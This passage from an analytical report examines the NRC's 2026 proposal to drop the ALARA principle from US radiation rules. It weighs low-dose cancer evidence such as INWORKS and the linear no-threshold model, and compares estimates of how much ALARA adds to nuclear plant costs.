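The former EPA staff accept that some people apply ALARA badly. They cite the cleanup of old nuclear sites, where licensees may remove contamination until radiation is close to natural background levels, even though the extra digging and transport create risks. They would keep the duty and add explicit stopping points through guidance and through inspection and enforcement policy. Unlike the NRC's plan, this would preserve a clear obligation to adopt measure A.

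The NRC considered clarifying ALARA and concluded that this would not solve the problem for long. Its experience partly supports that view, because plants spent more than the official prices for decades. But the proposed $5,200 test would also be in guidance, not in the regulation. If guidance can't control how inspectors interpret "reasonable", it may not control how they interpret "progressively increasing" precautions either. The NRC could put the price in the regulation and forbid inspectors to demand more, whether or not it kept the word ALARA.

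Other critics want larger changes. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre for nuclear energy, suggested in July 2025 that the NRC raise the public dose limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC did not change the limit, but it asked for comments on what a higher limit should be. Devanney's scheme of fixed limits with stated penalties would also go further than the graded approach, which still leaves companies to negotiate with the regulator over guidance, cost estimates and exceptions.

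Kriha and colleagues think that keeping the linear model makes the NRC's proposal more likely to survive in court, because the agency also decided to keep the model after a long review in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. If the NRC instead declared some dose safe, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind about the science. Under the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision, the NRC must still justify dropping ALARA, but it can base its explanation on practical experience.

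### What happens after a final rule

The NRC had not published a final radiation rule by late November 2026, when the 18 months in the president's order ran out. It had finished other parts of its overhaul. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order, which lets companies use data from government demonstration reactors in their licence applications. On 3 November the NRC published new procedures for disputes over licences. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the final version dropped two of the proposed restrictions, including limits on representation by people who aren't lawyers. The radiation rule could also change before the NRC adopts it.

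If the NRC removes ALARA, the duty may be hard to restore. The agency says the backfit test doesn't apply to its proposal because every change either relaxes a requirement or adds an option. Restoring ALARA later would impose a new requirement on licensed plants, so it would have to pass the test. A later commission could avoid the test by finding that ALARA was necessary for adequate protection, but the NRC now maintains that the dose limits are sufficient for that.

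Suppose worker doses rose by half after the change, and restoring ALARA would bring them back down. At an average reactor, that would avert about 26.5 person-rem a year, which the NRC would value at roughly $138,000. Restoring ALARA could pass the test only if it cost each plant less than that per year and the NRC could show that the dose reduction was substantial. The test, which was meant to keep rules from steadily tightening, would then make this relaxation difficult to reverse even if doses had clearly risen.

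## What the low-dose evidence supports

A major 2023 study of nuclear workers suggests that low doses are at least as harmful as the linear no-threshold model predicts, though no study can measure the effect of the very smallest doses. Many critics of the model believe that low doses have turned out to be less dangerous than regulators assumed in 1991, which would make the NRC's proposal easier to defend.

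### Why small doses are hard to study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the difficulty of detecting low-dose effects as a signal-to-noise problem. About 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers (all cancers except blood cancers such as leukaemia). The agency estimates that lifetime exposure at the public limit would raise that only to 20.35%.

Suppose researchers try to detect that rise by comparing an exposed group with an unexposed one. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

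*n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

Here *p₀* and *p₁* are the proportions of the unexposed and exposed groups who die of cancer. The factor of 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If *p₀* is 0.20 and *p₁* is 0.2035, each group needs about 206,000 people, and the researchers must follow them all until they die. The table repeats the calculation for other doses, using the international coefficient of 5% per sievert.

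| Total dose (millisieverts) | Expected cancer deaths | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 20.5% | 101,000 |
| 70 (seventy years at the public limit) | 20.35% | 206,000 |
| 10 | 20.05% | 10 million |
| 1 | 20.005% | 1 billion |

Because the formula squares the difference between the groups, a tenth of the dose requires about a hundred times as many people.

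Even a very large study can produce a wrong result if the groups differ in something besides radiation exposure. Suppose smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If smokers made up 30% of the unexposed group and 32.3% of the exposed group, the exposed group would have about 0.35 percentage points more cancer deaths even if radiation were harmless. If the unexposed group had more smokers by the same margin, the difference would hide a real effect of that size.

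### The atomic-bomb survivors

Most estimates of radiation risk come from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs since 1950. It includes men and women of all ages, with doses from almost nothing to several grays. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body. For the gamma rays and X-rays that matter most here, one gray is about one sievert, or 100 rem.

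Atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas a nuclear worker receives a similar total over decades. Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, therefore compared 45,625 survivors with 259,350 nuclear workers exposed at similar ages and in similar periods. Death rates from solid cancers rose by 28% per gray among the survivors (90% confidence interval 18% to 38%) and by 29% per gray among the workers (7% to 53%). A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of such studies.

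In 2012 the Life Span Study's researchers also reported that their best estimate of the threshold was zero, but they could not rule out one as high as about 150 milligrays. Someone exposed at the public limit would need 150 years to accumulate that much.

### Nuclear workers

The workers in that comparison belong to the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), which pools records from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, updated it with at least ten more years of data from each country. They matched the radiation-badge records of 309,932 workers to death records. By the end of the study 103,553 of the workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers of the same age, sex, country and social class who had different doses, and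 fitted this model:

*death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × total dose)*

They estimated β at 0.52 per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. A worker with a total dose of 100 milligrays would therefore have a solid-cancer death rate about 5% above the baseline. If about 20% of people die of solid cancers without the exposure, the estimate implies roughly 10 percentage points of added risk per gray, twice the international coefficient that regulators use. A fuller conversion would allow for age and other causes of death, but even the low end of the interval gives a risk close to that coefficient.

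The effect is still small in absolute terms. According to *INWORKS2*, a British government guidance page of April 2026, the average worker's total dose was 17.7 milligrays. At 52% per gray, that dose raises the death rate by about 0.9%, so radiation would account for roughly 260 of the 28,089 deaths. A modest difference in smoking between high-dose and low-dose workers could create or hide an effect of that size. Richardson and colleagues could not adjust for smoking directly, but the estimate changed only modestly when they excluded lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lungs, which smoking and asbestos often cause. It also stayed above zero when they left out any one country.

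An earlier study of 15 countries did not pass that last test. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, a review article, reports that the study's result was no longer statistically significant without the Canadian workers, whose dose records were uncertain. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years and reported a lower estimate than INWORKS. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the two results are not independent. The table compares the estimates.

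| Study | People | Cancers counted | Rise in death rate per gray or sievert | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic-bomb survivors (Leuraud and colleagues) | 45,625 | Solid | 28% | 18% to 38% |
| INWORKS, comparable workers (Leuraud and colleagues) | 259,350 | Solid | 29% | 7% to 53% |
| INWORKS update (Richardson and colleagues) | 309,932 | Solid | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| British registry (Haylock and colleagues) | 167,003 | All except leukaemia | 28% | 6% to 53% |
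| 15 countries, including Canada | 407,391 | All | 97% | 27% to 180% |

The last interval is a 95% interval and the others are 90%. Leukaemia shows a steeper proportional rise than solid cancers. The first INWORKS estimate was 296% per gray, and the 2024 update gave 268%, with a 90% interval of 113% to 455%. But leukaemia is rare, so this large proportional rise means relatively few deaths.

The most surprising result in the 2023 update is that the estimated rise per gray roughly doubled when Richardson and colleagues considered only total doses below 100 milligrays. The estimate was still statistically significant when they included only doses below 50 milligrays. (Pappas gives the low-dose range as under 100 millirem, but 100 milligrays is about 10,000 millirem.) If there were a threshold near 100 milligrays, the rise per gray below it should have been close to zero.

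The steeper slope has other possible explanations. Suppose that workers with higher doses also smoke slightly more, and that this raises their cancer death rate by 2%. This error adds 4% per gray to the slope if the doses span 500 milligrays, but 40% per gray if they span 50. Estimates from a narrow range of low doses are therefore much more sensitive to bias.

Badge readings from the industry's early years were also less reliable, and workers hired then show a much lower risk per unit of dose than those hired later. Many of the highest doses date from those years, so bad records could have flattened the slope over the full range. It may also have been that only unusually healthy people stayed in the job long enough to accumulate high doses. The British guidance concludes that it would be premature to abandon the linear model based on this study. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a summary by Canada's nuclear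 regulator, calls the study's results comparable to those from the atomic-bomb survivors.

The Million Person Study may eventually give a more precise answer. It covers 34 groups of American workers and veterans, including nuclear plant workers, industrial radiographers, medical staff, soldiers present at weapons tests, and women who painted watch dials with radium. Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that the study's researchers have already published more than 80 papers and have measured doses consistently enough to combine the groups later. They have not yet done so, so there is no single estimate to compare with INWORKS. Results from individual groups have been mixed. In 2022 the researchers reported a link between dose and leukaemia among about 135,000 nuclear power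 workers, but little sign of a link with solid cancers.

### DNA repair and the case for a threshold

Cells constantly repair damaged DNA, and critics of the linear model often cite this as a reason to expect a threshold. They argue that a small dose, or a large one spread over many years, should do no harm if cells can repair the damage as fast as it occurs.

The usual reply depends on how radiation reaches a cell. It passes through the body in separate tracks, and at low doses most cells receive no track while a few receive one. Halving the dose halves the number of cells hit but doesn't change what happens inside each of them:

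*added risk = number of cells hit × chance that a hit leads to cancer*

If cells repair 99% of the dangerous damage, the risk is a hundred times lower than it would be without repair, but still proportional to dose. There is a threshold only if repair works perfectly at low doses or if a single radiation track can never cause cancer. NRC staff considered both unlikely in 2012. EPA has noted that a single track can damage DNA in several places close together, and cells often make mistakes when they repair such clusters.

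Wagner and colleagues give a good answer to this argument. They point out that the chance in the formula may itself depend on the dose. In some experiments, a small dose made cells more resistant to a larger one later. Repair also seems to work better when radiation arrives slowly. If small doses stimulate repair enough, they could prevent more cancers than they cause, as supporters of hormesis believe. But other effects could make small doses more harmful than the linear model predicts. Cells hit by radiation can send signals that damage their neighbours, and some cells pass on genetic instability that lasts for many generations. The biology gives good reason to doubt that the relationship is exactly linear, but it doesn't show whether the risk from small doses is higher or lower than the linear model predicts.

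Wagner and colleagues also point to places with high natural radiation. In Yangjiang, China, people receive about 640 millirem a year, compared with 210 in neighbouring areas, and researchers have found no significant increase in cancer. Studies in Kerala, India, and Ramsar, Iran, where some doses are far higher, have found no clear evidence of harm. However, the difference in Yangjiang adds up to about 215 millisieverts over fifty years, for which the linear model predicts roughly one extra cancer death per 100 people. If about 20% of people would die of cancer anyway, detecting that increase would require about 22,000 people in each group, followed until death and closely matched for smoking, diet and medical care. Wagner and colleagues themselves cite a review that warns against reading too much into these studies.

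Similar problems affect the evidence that low doses are beneficial. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, a review sympathetic to the idea, notes that regions with high background radiation often have fewer cancers but also tend to be at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where researchers found unusually low cancer mortality. Six years later, another team compared residents by the radon levels in their homes and found no difference.

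Wagner and colleagues also suggest that human repair mechanisms may date from a time when the earth was more radioactive. They estimate that natural doses peaked two billion years ago at about 700 millirem a year, little more than twice the US natural background today. Repair could have let organisms survive and reproduce at such doses without preventing every cancer.

Nuclear workers provide a more direct test because they receive small doses over many years, which gives their cells time to repair the damage. If repair made such doses harmless, the workers' cancer rates shouldn't rise with dose. In INWORKS, they rose at least as steeply per gray as among atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant. But a meta-analysis by Shore and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues cite, found a smaller effect when people received their doses slowly. That would be a reason to lower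 the slope of the line, but not evidence of a threshold below which radiation is harmless.

### How institutions read the same evidence

In *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), the NRC explained why it refused the three petitions against the linear model. It accepted that some studies supported the petitioners and that the effects of low doses were uncertain, but found no convincing evidence of a threshold. The National Cancer Institute told the agency that the petitioners had cited studies selectively, sometimes relying on old analyses that later research on the same people had contradicted. Federal occupational-health researchers said the arguments were essentially the ones a National Academy of Sciences committee had rejected in 2006.

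The table summarises the main positions, most of which come from the NRC's refusal and the Idaho report.

| Institution | Reading of the evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| French science and medicine academies, 2005 | Doubtful that the linear model holds at low doses | Useful for setting rules above 1 rem |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 2006 | Most evidence suggests some risk even at low doses | Consistent with the linear model |
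| UN radiation committee, 2012 | Very uncertain at doses near natural background | Don't estimate deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations |
| US National Council on Radiation Protection, 2018 | Most studies of people fit the model, with a few notable exceptions | Keep it, perhaps with a lower slope |
| Health Physics Society, 2019 | Effects below 10 rem not statistically different from zero | The model can't reliably predict cancers from low doses |
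| NRC, 2021 | No convincing evidence of a threshold | Keep the model and ALARA |
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2025 | Current rules probably too cautious | Drop ALARA and raise the public limit to 500 millirem |
| NRC, 2026 | No accepted replacement for the linear model | Keep the model, drop ALARA |

These bodies disagree more about what to do when the data are insufficient than about the data themselves. The Health Physics Society's statement, for example, is compatible with the linear model. If a study estimates a rise of 30% per gray with an interval from −30% to 90%, the result is statistically compatible with both no rise and a rise of 52% per gray.

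The Idaho paper goes further, stating that studies have "consistently failed" to find significant harm below 10,000 millirem when people receive the dose slowly. That is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, where the effect was still significant below 5,000 millirem. The paper also cites the earlier INWORKS estimate of 47% per gray, although the later, larger estimate had been available for two years.

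The argument for the proposed public limit also confuses annual and total doses. The proposal describes 500 millirem a year as well below the level where effects might become detectable, which it puts at about 10,000 millirem. But most research on people concerns total doses, and someone exposed at the new limit would reach 10,000 millirem in 20 years and 35,000 in 70. Under the linear model, those 70 years would add about 1.75 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, compared with 0.35 at the present limit. Annual doses would be the right measure if cells fully repaired each year's damage before the next year began, but the proposal would need evidence of that, and the INWORKS results count against it.

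In 2026 the NRC declined to set a safe dose, partly because of a 2020 analysis of people exposed to 10 rem or less. The analysis concluded that if a threshold for cancer exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. Such a threshold might have very little practical effect, because natural radiation gives the average American about 310 millirem a year. A child would reach 1 rem at age three, and any dose from a nuclear plant would add to that. A 1 rem threshold would matter only if it applied to the dose above natural background, or to the dose received in a short period.

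The worker limit is harder to defend on this evidence than the public one. In the Associated Press story *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (KIRO 7), the NRC claims its limits are well below levels associated with health effects. But a worker at the annual limit of 5 rem would accumulate 10 rem in two years, and INWORKS found increased cancer mortality below that total. Richardson, the study's lead author, told Pappas that a career at the limit would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime cancer risk, apparently including cancers that people survive. For other workplace hazards, US safety regulators consider one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk. Few radiation workers come near the limit, however.

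The INWORKS update is an important exception to Kriha and colleagues' view that little new evidence has appeared since 2021, and it does not support weaker dose limits. The case for dropping ALARA therefore has to rest on cost and on how people apply it.

### Whether the burden of proof is a ratchet

Critics could reply that the rules for judging evidence decide the outcome in advance. In 2021 the NRC required convincing evidence of a threshold, as it had in 1991. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued in its comment on the petitions, *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation*, that the model should no longer be the default. Chalmers makes a similar complaint.

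The sample sizes above make this a serious objection. Suppose there is a threshold at 100 millisieverts. To show directly that 10 millisieverts is harmless, researchers would have to distinguish a 20% death rate from one of 20.05%. That would take about 10 million people in each group, and nobody will ever run a study that large. If the NRC insists on such proof, it will keep the linear model whether or not a threshold exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency admits that the linear model is also "probably not provable" at low doses, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

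Even reports of the NRC's conclusion can blur the burden of proof. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists credits the agency with reaffirming a scientific consensus that no level of exposure is safe. The NRC made the weaker finding that there is no consensus that a safe level exists. That would also be true if scientists didn't know whether one does.

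However, a standard of proof is a ratchet only if tightening the rules takes weaker evidence than loosening them. In the late 1990s some researchers argued that low doses were much more harmful than the linear model implied, partly because of genetic instability in the descendants of irradiated cells. The International Atomic Energy Agency considered the argument and kept the model. The 2023 INWORKS result suggested a steeper slope at low doses, and three years later the NRC proposed to relax its rules. The linear model seems hard to change in either direction, much like the 5 rem worker limit.

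Defenders of the model can also argue that it needs no special protection because it is simply the best estimate. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements said something close to this in 2001, when it found no alternative more plausible. A regulator doesn't have to be certain that the line is correct to use it. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 5% per sievert, a 30% chance that low doses are harmless, and a 20% chance that the risk is 10% per sievert:

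*expected risk = (0.5 × 5%) + (0.3 × 0%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 4.5% per sievert*

That is close to the linear estimate, even though the regulator takes the possibility of a threshold seriously. The linear estimate could be too high or too low, and these two possibilities nearly cancel out.

But the same reasoning requires regulators to update the estimate as evidence accumulates. Suppose new research raises the probability that low doses are harmless to 60%, and lowers the other two to 30% and 10%. The expected risk falls to 2.5% per sievert, and measure B in the earlier example would no longer pass the cost test. A regulator who waits for convincing evidence of a threshold would change nothing, because a 60% probability is well short of proof. Applying the burden of proof this way could keep a rule too strict for decades.

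Specialists avoided part of this problem by lowering their risk estimates for small doses received slowly, without waiting for proof of a threshold. The INWORKS results now cast doubt on that reduction, and a regulator who followed the best estimate would have to consider reversing it.

The institutions' own descriptions of the model make the best-estimate defence less convincing. The ICRP calls it a "prudent judgement". John Boice, then president of the US radiation council, wrote in 2017 that it was useful for protection but not an appropriate way to assess risk. In 2021 the NRC also said it didn't use the model to assess the actual risk of low doses. Yet a year later it based its value for a person-rem on a linear risk coefficient, which makes sense only if the coefficient estimates the actual risk. If regulators have chosen a cautious figure, they should say how much of it is caution,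 so that a cost test doesn't treat the whole figure as expected harm. On present evidence the margin of caution may be small or even negative, since the INWORKS estimate is higher than the coefficient.

The NRC could reduce the problem by stating in advance which findings would change its figures, and by how much. The Million Person Study offers a good opportunity because nobody yet knows its combined result. If the agency announced now how it would revise the value of a person-rem for a slope of 10% or 80% per gray, neither side could demand a higher standard of proof after seeing the result.

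## How much the radiation rules cost

Because research on low doses does not support weaker rules, the case for dropping ALARA depends on how much it costs. Safety regulation has made American nuclear plants more expensive, but ALARA is only part of that regulation, and no study has measured its share of the added cost. The available evidence suggests that accident protection, delays and poor construction management have probably cost much more.

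Arguments about cost often combine these expenses. The table lists some typical ones, the reason for each, and whether a plant could avoid it if the NRC dropped ALARA but kept its other rules.

| Expense | Reason for it | Avoidable without ALARA? |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that cuts a worker's yearly dose from 1 rem to 0.5 | ALARA | Yes |
| Shield that cuts a worker's yearly dose from 8 rem to 4 | Dose limit | No |
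| Emergency cooling system | Accident protection | No |
| Environmental impact statement | Environmental law | No |
| Wages of a crew waiting for late drawings | Poor management | No |
| Interest on loans during a long licence review | Whatever the reviewers were examining | Only if it was routine doses |

Some of what plants spend because of ALARA is also well spent. Only the spending on measures that fail the cost test is wasted.

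### The NRC's estimate of savings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that its 2026 proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year, the agency itself about $704,000, and the states that license radioactive materials about $244,000. These savings are for the whole package, including the changes to reporting and to the rules for hospital patients, so the changes to ALARA account for only part of them.

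The Environmental Protection Network divided the industry's savings by more than 17,000 licences and got about $560 per licence. That average includes both small clinics and nuclear power plants, but even if all the savings went to the country's roughly 93 power reactors, each would save only about $102,000 a year, in an industry that sells more than $40 billion of electricity annually.

Much of the saving may come from less paperwork. The Commission expects licensees to spend about 37,300 fewer hours a year on records and reports. If an hour of staff time costs $150, that is worth $5.6 million, more than half the total saving. Industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to inspect welds and pipes, would account for 89% of the hours saved. NRC's *Supporting Statement for Information Collections* attributes this to the removal of five duties that the rules assign to their radiation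 safety officers, such as overseeing training and surveys. Only one of the five mentions ALARA. Power reactors would keep their annual reports on radioactive releases on file instead of sending them to the Commission, which expects this change to save them no time.

An estimate of this kind compares what licensees will spend with and without the new rule. It can't measure the cost of past design choices, because concrete poured in 1975 costs the same either way. It also leaves out any company that gave up on a reactor because of the expense, since it has no licence. The NRC expects nobody to hold a licence under its new rules for advanced reactors between 2027 and 2029, although developers can still use the older rules. Existing plants may keep their current practices, so a low estimate could mean either that ALARA costs little or that plants will keep paying for it.

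The Nuclear Regulatory Commission believes the full cost is larger. It suggests that ALARA may harm society more than the low doses of radiation themselves, by discouraging the use of nuclear power. It also lists the ALARA provision among rules that could keep new companies out of the market, but it doesn't name a company or a reactor that ALARA has stopped. *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) objects that the agency also gave no data on ALARA violations or their cost.

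The estimate could also be too high. The Environmental Protection Network points out that EPA's own standards for nuclear plants would still apply, so plants may not be able to release as much as the new rules would allow. The State Attorneys General expect small licensees to need consultants to interpret the graded approach, and $560 would pay for only a few hours of their time. The NRC answers that any programme that complies with the current rules will comply with the new ones, so nobody has to change anything.

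### A much larger estimate

Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) includes radiation protection among the overly conservative requirements that people blame for the cost of nuclear energy. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, concludes in *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* that revised standards could save between $4 billion and $70 billion by 2050. New construction accounts for between $200 million and $40 billion of this, and existing reactors for the rest.

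At $9.53 million a year, the NRC's proposal would save industry about $240 million over 25 years, so even the lower of the Breakthrough Institute's totals is about 17 times as large. One reason is that the Institute considers radiation standards in general and assumes that designers will take advantage of the changes to varying degrees. It used cost data, scenarios for how many reactors companies will build, and the judgement of specialists. Its highest figure for new construction is 200 times its lowest, so the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

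Even a $40 billion saving would be a modest share of what new reactors cost. President Trump's goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050 requires about 300 gigawatts of new capacity. Spread over that capacity, $40 billion is $133 per kilowatt, or about 2% of the cost of a $6,000-per-kilowatt plant. If companies built only 100 gigawatts, the saving would be $400 per kilowatt, or about 7%. Either saving would help developers but is too small to explain why nuclear plants became several times more expensive.

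Some opponents of the radiation rules agree that ALARA is not the main expense. Alex Epstein, in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, calls the $9.5 million saving tiny. He blames the public dose limit, which he considers 50 times too strict, and the linear model behind it. He says the Breakthrough Institute puts the benefits of rejecting that model in the tens of billions of dollars, though the institute's range starts at $4 billion.

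EPA's studies of releases into the air found no plant that exceeded a tenth of the limit, though plants should be struggling to meet it if Epstein is right about it. Raising the limit would therefore save money only if plants could then remove equipment, and they need much of it for accidents.

### Why construction costs rose

The most detailed study of US construction costs, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), uses five decades of data to find which components of a plant's cost grew. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper. On recent projects, workers' productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

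Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the concrete and steel shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. That part has little to do with ALARA, since the thick shell is mainly meant to contain accidents rather than to reduce the small doses from normal operation.

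Regulators may still be responsible for part of the large share of soft costs. Redrawing a pipe layout counts as a soft cost whether the regulator changed a rule or the first drawing was wrong. Bernard Cohen blamed changing rules for much of this rework. But some projects have gone badly for other reasons. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, work on two new reactors began before engineers had completed the detailed design, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The reactors opened about seven years late, at more than twice the original budget.

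Delay is expensive because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build, the owner spends the same amount at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 8%:

*total cost = yearly spending × [(1.08)ⁿ − 1] ÷ 0.08*

The total is about $5.9 billion if construction takes five years (*n* = 5) and about $7.2 billion if the same plant takes ten. The extra $1.3 billion or so is more than a century of the savings that the NRC expects its proposal to bring to the entire industry.

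In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the *overnight cost* of 349 reactors, more than half of the world's total, in seven countries. Overnight cost leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in a single night. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more gently in several other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nothing about nuclear technology makes rising costs inevitable.

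In a 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler argued that overnight costs conceal what buyers pay and that early demonstration reactors distort the trends. Gilbert and colleagues, replying the same year, also criticised the omission of interest and cost overruns. Lovering and colleagues answered that overnight costs allow a fairer comparison between countries with different interest rates. That is a reasonable defence if the question is how much steel and labour a plant needs, but overnight costs are a poor guide to the effects of regulation because they omit much of the expense that a slow regulator can cause.

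The comparison still shows that ALARA alone can't explain why costs rose sharply in one country and fell in another, because the ICRP's advice shaped radiation protection in all seven. The explanation must include how each country applied the principle, or some other factor.

### Licensing delays and safety

Licensing reactors in the United States took much longer from about 1970. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured how long regulators took to review each reactor. Before a 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, they took an average of 14 months to issue a construction permit. They took 40 months for applications pending at the time of the ruling and 33 months for later ones. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for reactors under review at the time.

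The ruling required the Atomic Energy Commission to write its own environmental impact statements and consider more than radiation. It had little to do with routine radiation doses. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency adjusted. But Benson notes that reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s and that those for operating licences kept getting longer through the 1970s, so the ruling can't fully explain the longer reviews.

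Benson also summarises a 1979 study by Linda Cohen (not the physicist Bernard Cohen) that comes closer to isolating the effect of radiation rules. Cohen compared construction permit cases from the same year to estimate how much longer a permit took when opponents raised each kind of objection at public hearings.

| Subject of the objection | Added delay (months) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or containing accidents | 11.2 | 3.5 |
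| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Compliance with environmental-review law | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Radiation from routine operation | No significant effect | – |

Linda Cohen's study is the best evidence that concern about routine doses did not cause the licensing delays. She concluded that they came mainly from the regulator's doubts about reactor safety, not from opponents' legal tactics. However, her method compares plants only with others from the same year, so it would miss a requirement that delayed every plant equally. It also measures only time. If an applicant added $20 million of shielding to avoid an argument about ALARA, the permit might arrive on schedule, and her results would not include the cost of the shielding.

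The longer reviews may have made plants safer. Benson found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents per month once the reactor was running. He controlled for the reactor's age and technical features, and for economic and political conditions. If that relationship held for large changes, lengthening a review from 21 months to 46 would mean about 27% fewer incidents.

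But Benson says that his data can't establish cause and effect. A careful company might both take longer over its application and run its plant better, in which case a faster review would have done no harm. Minor incidents are also an uncertain guide to the risk of a serious accident. The study weakens the claim that the added scrutiny achieved nothing, but it doesn't show that the improvement was worth the cost.

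### South Korea

South Korea follows the same international ALARA principle as the United States, and its dose limit for workers is stricter. Yet in the data that Lovering and colleagues collected, its construction costs fell as it built more reactors. Those falling costs conflict with Devanney's argument that ALARA always pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its rivals.

Devanney replies that politics restrains the Korean regulator. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission reports to the prime minister, whom the president appoints. He says the head of a power company who dislikes a ruling can complain to someone close to the president, and the responsible official's career is soon in danger. According to Devanney, the regulator's behaviour changed completely when Moon Jae-in, who opposed nuclear power, became president in 2017, and changed back when Yoon Suk Yeol replaced him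 in 2022. Devanney suspects something similar happens in China, but admits he knows little about the Chinese system.

If this is right, the principle alone does not make plants expensive. Devanney's account also implies that radiation requirements for similar reactors should have become more expensive under Moon and cheaper under Yoon. Someone could check this, but he offers no figures, and Moon also tried to phase out nuclear power, which would have disrupted projects even if the radiation rules had stayed the same.

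South Korea had other advantages. The same companies built similar reactors one after another, often several at a site, so workers could apply what they had learned. Critics have questioned the cost figures because they came from the country's own nuclear industry. Some of the savings may also have come from poor quality control. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The comparison therefore shows that reactors can be built cheaply under ALARA, but not how much ALARA adds to the cost.

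In 2019, with ALARA in force, the NRC certified a version of South Korea's main reactor design, the APR-1400. At least for this design, the American radiation rules did not require a fundamentally different reactor. Nobody has built one in the United States, but most of any difference in price between the two countries would probably come from how companies built it and how inspectors supervised them.

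### ALARA's share

For plants already in operation, a rough calculation can show how large ALARA's cost might be. Between 1995 and 2024, the yearly collective dose at an average US power reactor fell from 199 person-rem to 53, a reduction of 146. The industry's spending benchmarks exceed $5,200 per person-rem by a significant margin, so suppose that plants paid $30,000 for each person-rem they averted, and that ALARA was the only reason:

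*146 × $30,000 = about $4.4 million per reactor per year*

An average reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this adds about 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour. Across all the country's reactors, the cost would be roughly $400 million a year, or about 1% of the value of their electricity. At $5,200 per person-rem, the same dose reductions would be worth only about $70 million. The difference of $330 million a year would be a serious waste, about 35 times what the NRC expects its proposal to save. But it would be far too small to explain why nuclear power struggles to compete.

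The calculation leaves out reductions before 1995 and any shielding that designers included from the start. It may also attribute too much to ALARA, since some of the reductions saved labour or came from better equipment that plants would have bought anyway. The design costs are the larger uncertainty. If ALARA makes walls thicker and buildings bigger, it could add to the cost of concrete, labour and interest, and these costs would be hard to separate from the cost of accident protection.

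Deleting ALARA from the radiation rules would leave the accident rules in place. Devanney might still object that a narrow definition of ALARA understates the damage, because the same way of thinking affects the accident rules.

The evidence is therefore consistent with the claim that regulation helped make American plants expensive, and with the narrower claim that plants spend more on reducing small doses than the health benefits justify. It does not support the claim that ALARA priced nuclear power out of the market.

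To measure ALARA's share properly, engineers would have to price the same reactor twice:

*ALARA's cost = cost under all current rules − cost of the same plant without ALARA*

The second version would still have to meet the dose limits and every rule about accidents. Builders could also record why they made each design change and whether it delayed the work. Researchers could then distinguish a shield that a company added to satisfy an inspector from one it needed to meet the limit. Interest should count as a cost of ALARA only when an ALARA requirement delayed the whole project.

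The Energy Department's decision to drop ALARA in January 2026 may make a real comparison possible. A company could build a test reactor under the department's rules, then apply to the NRC for a commercial version while the NRC still requires ALARA. The changes it had to make would show what ALARA adds to the design, if the company published its costs and separated the changes made for ALARA from those that a larger or permanent plant needs anyway.

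## When safety standards have been relaxed

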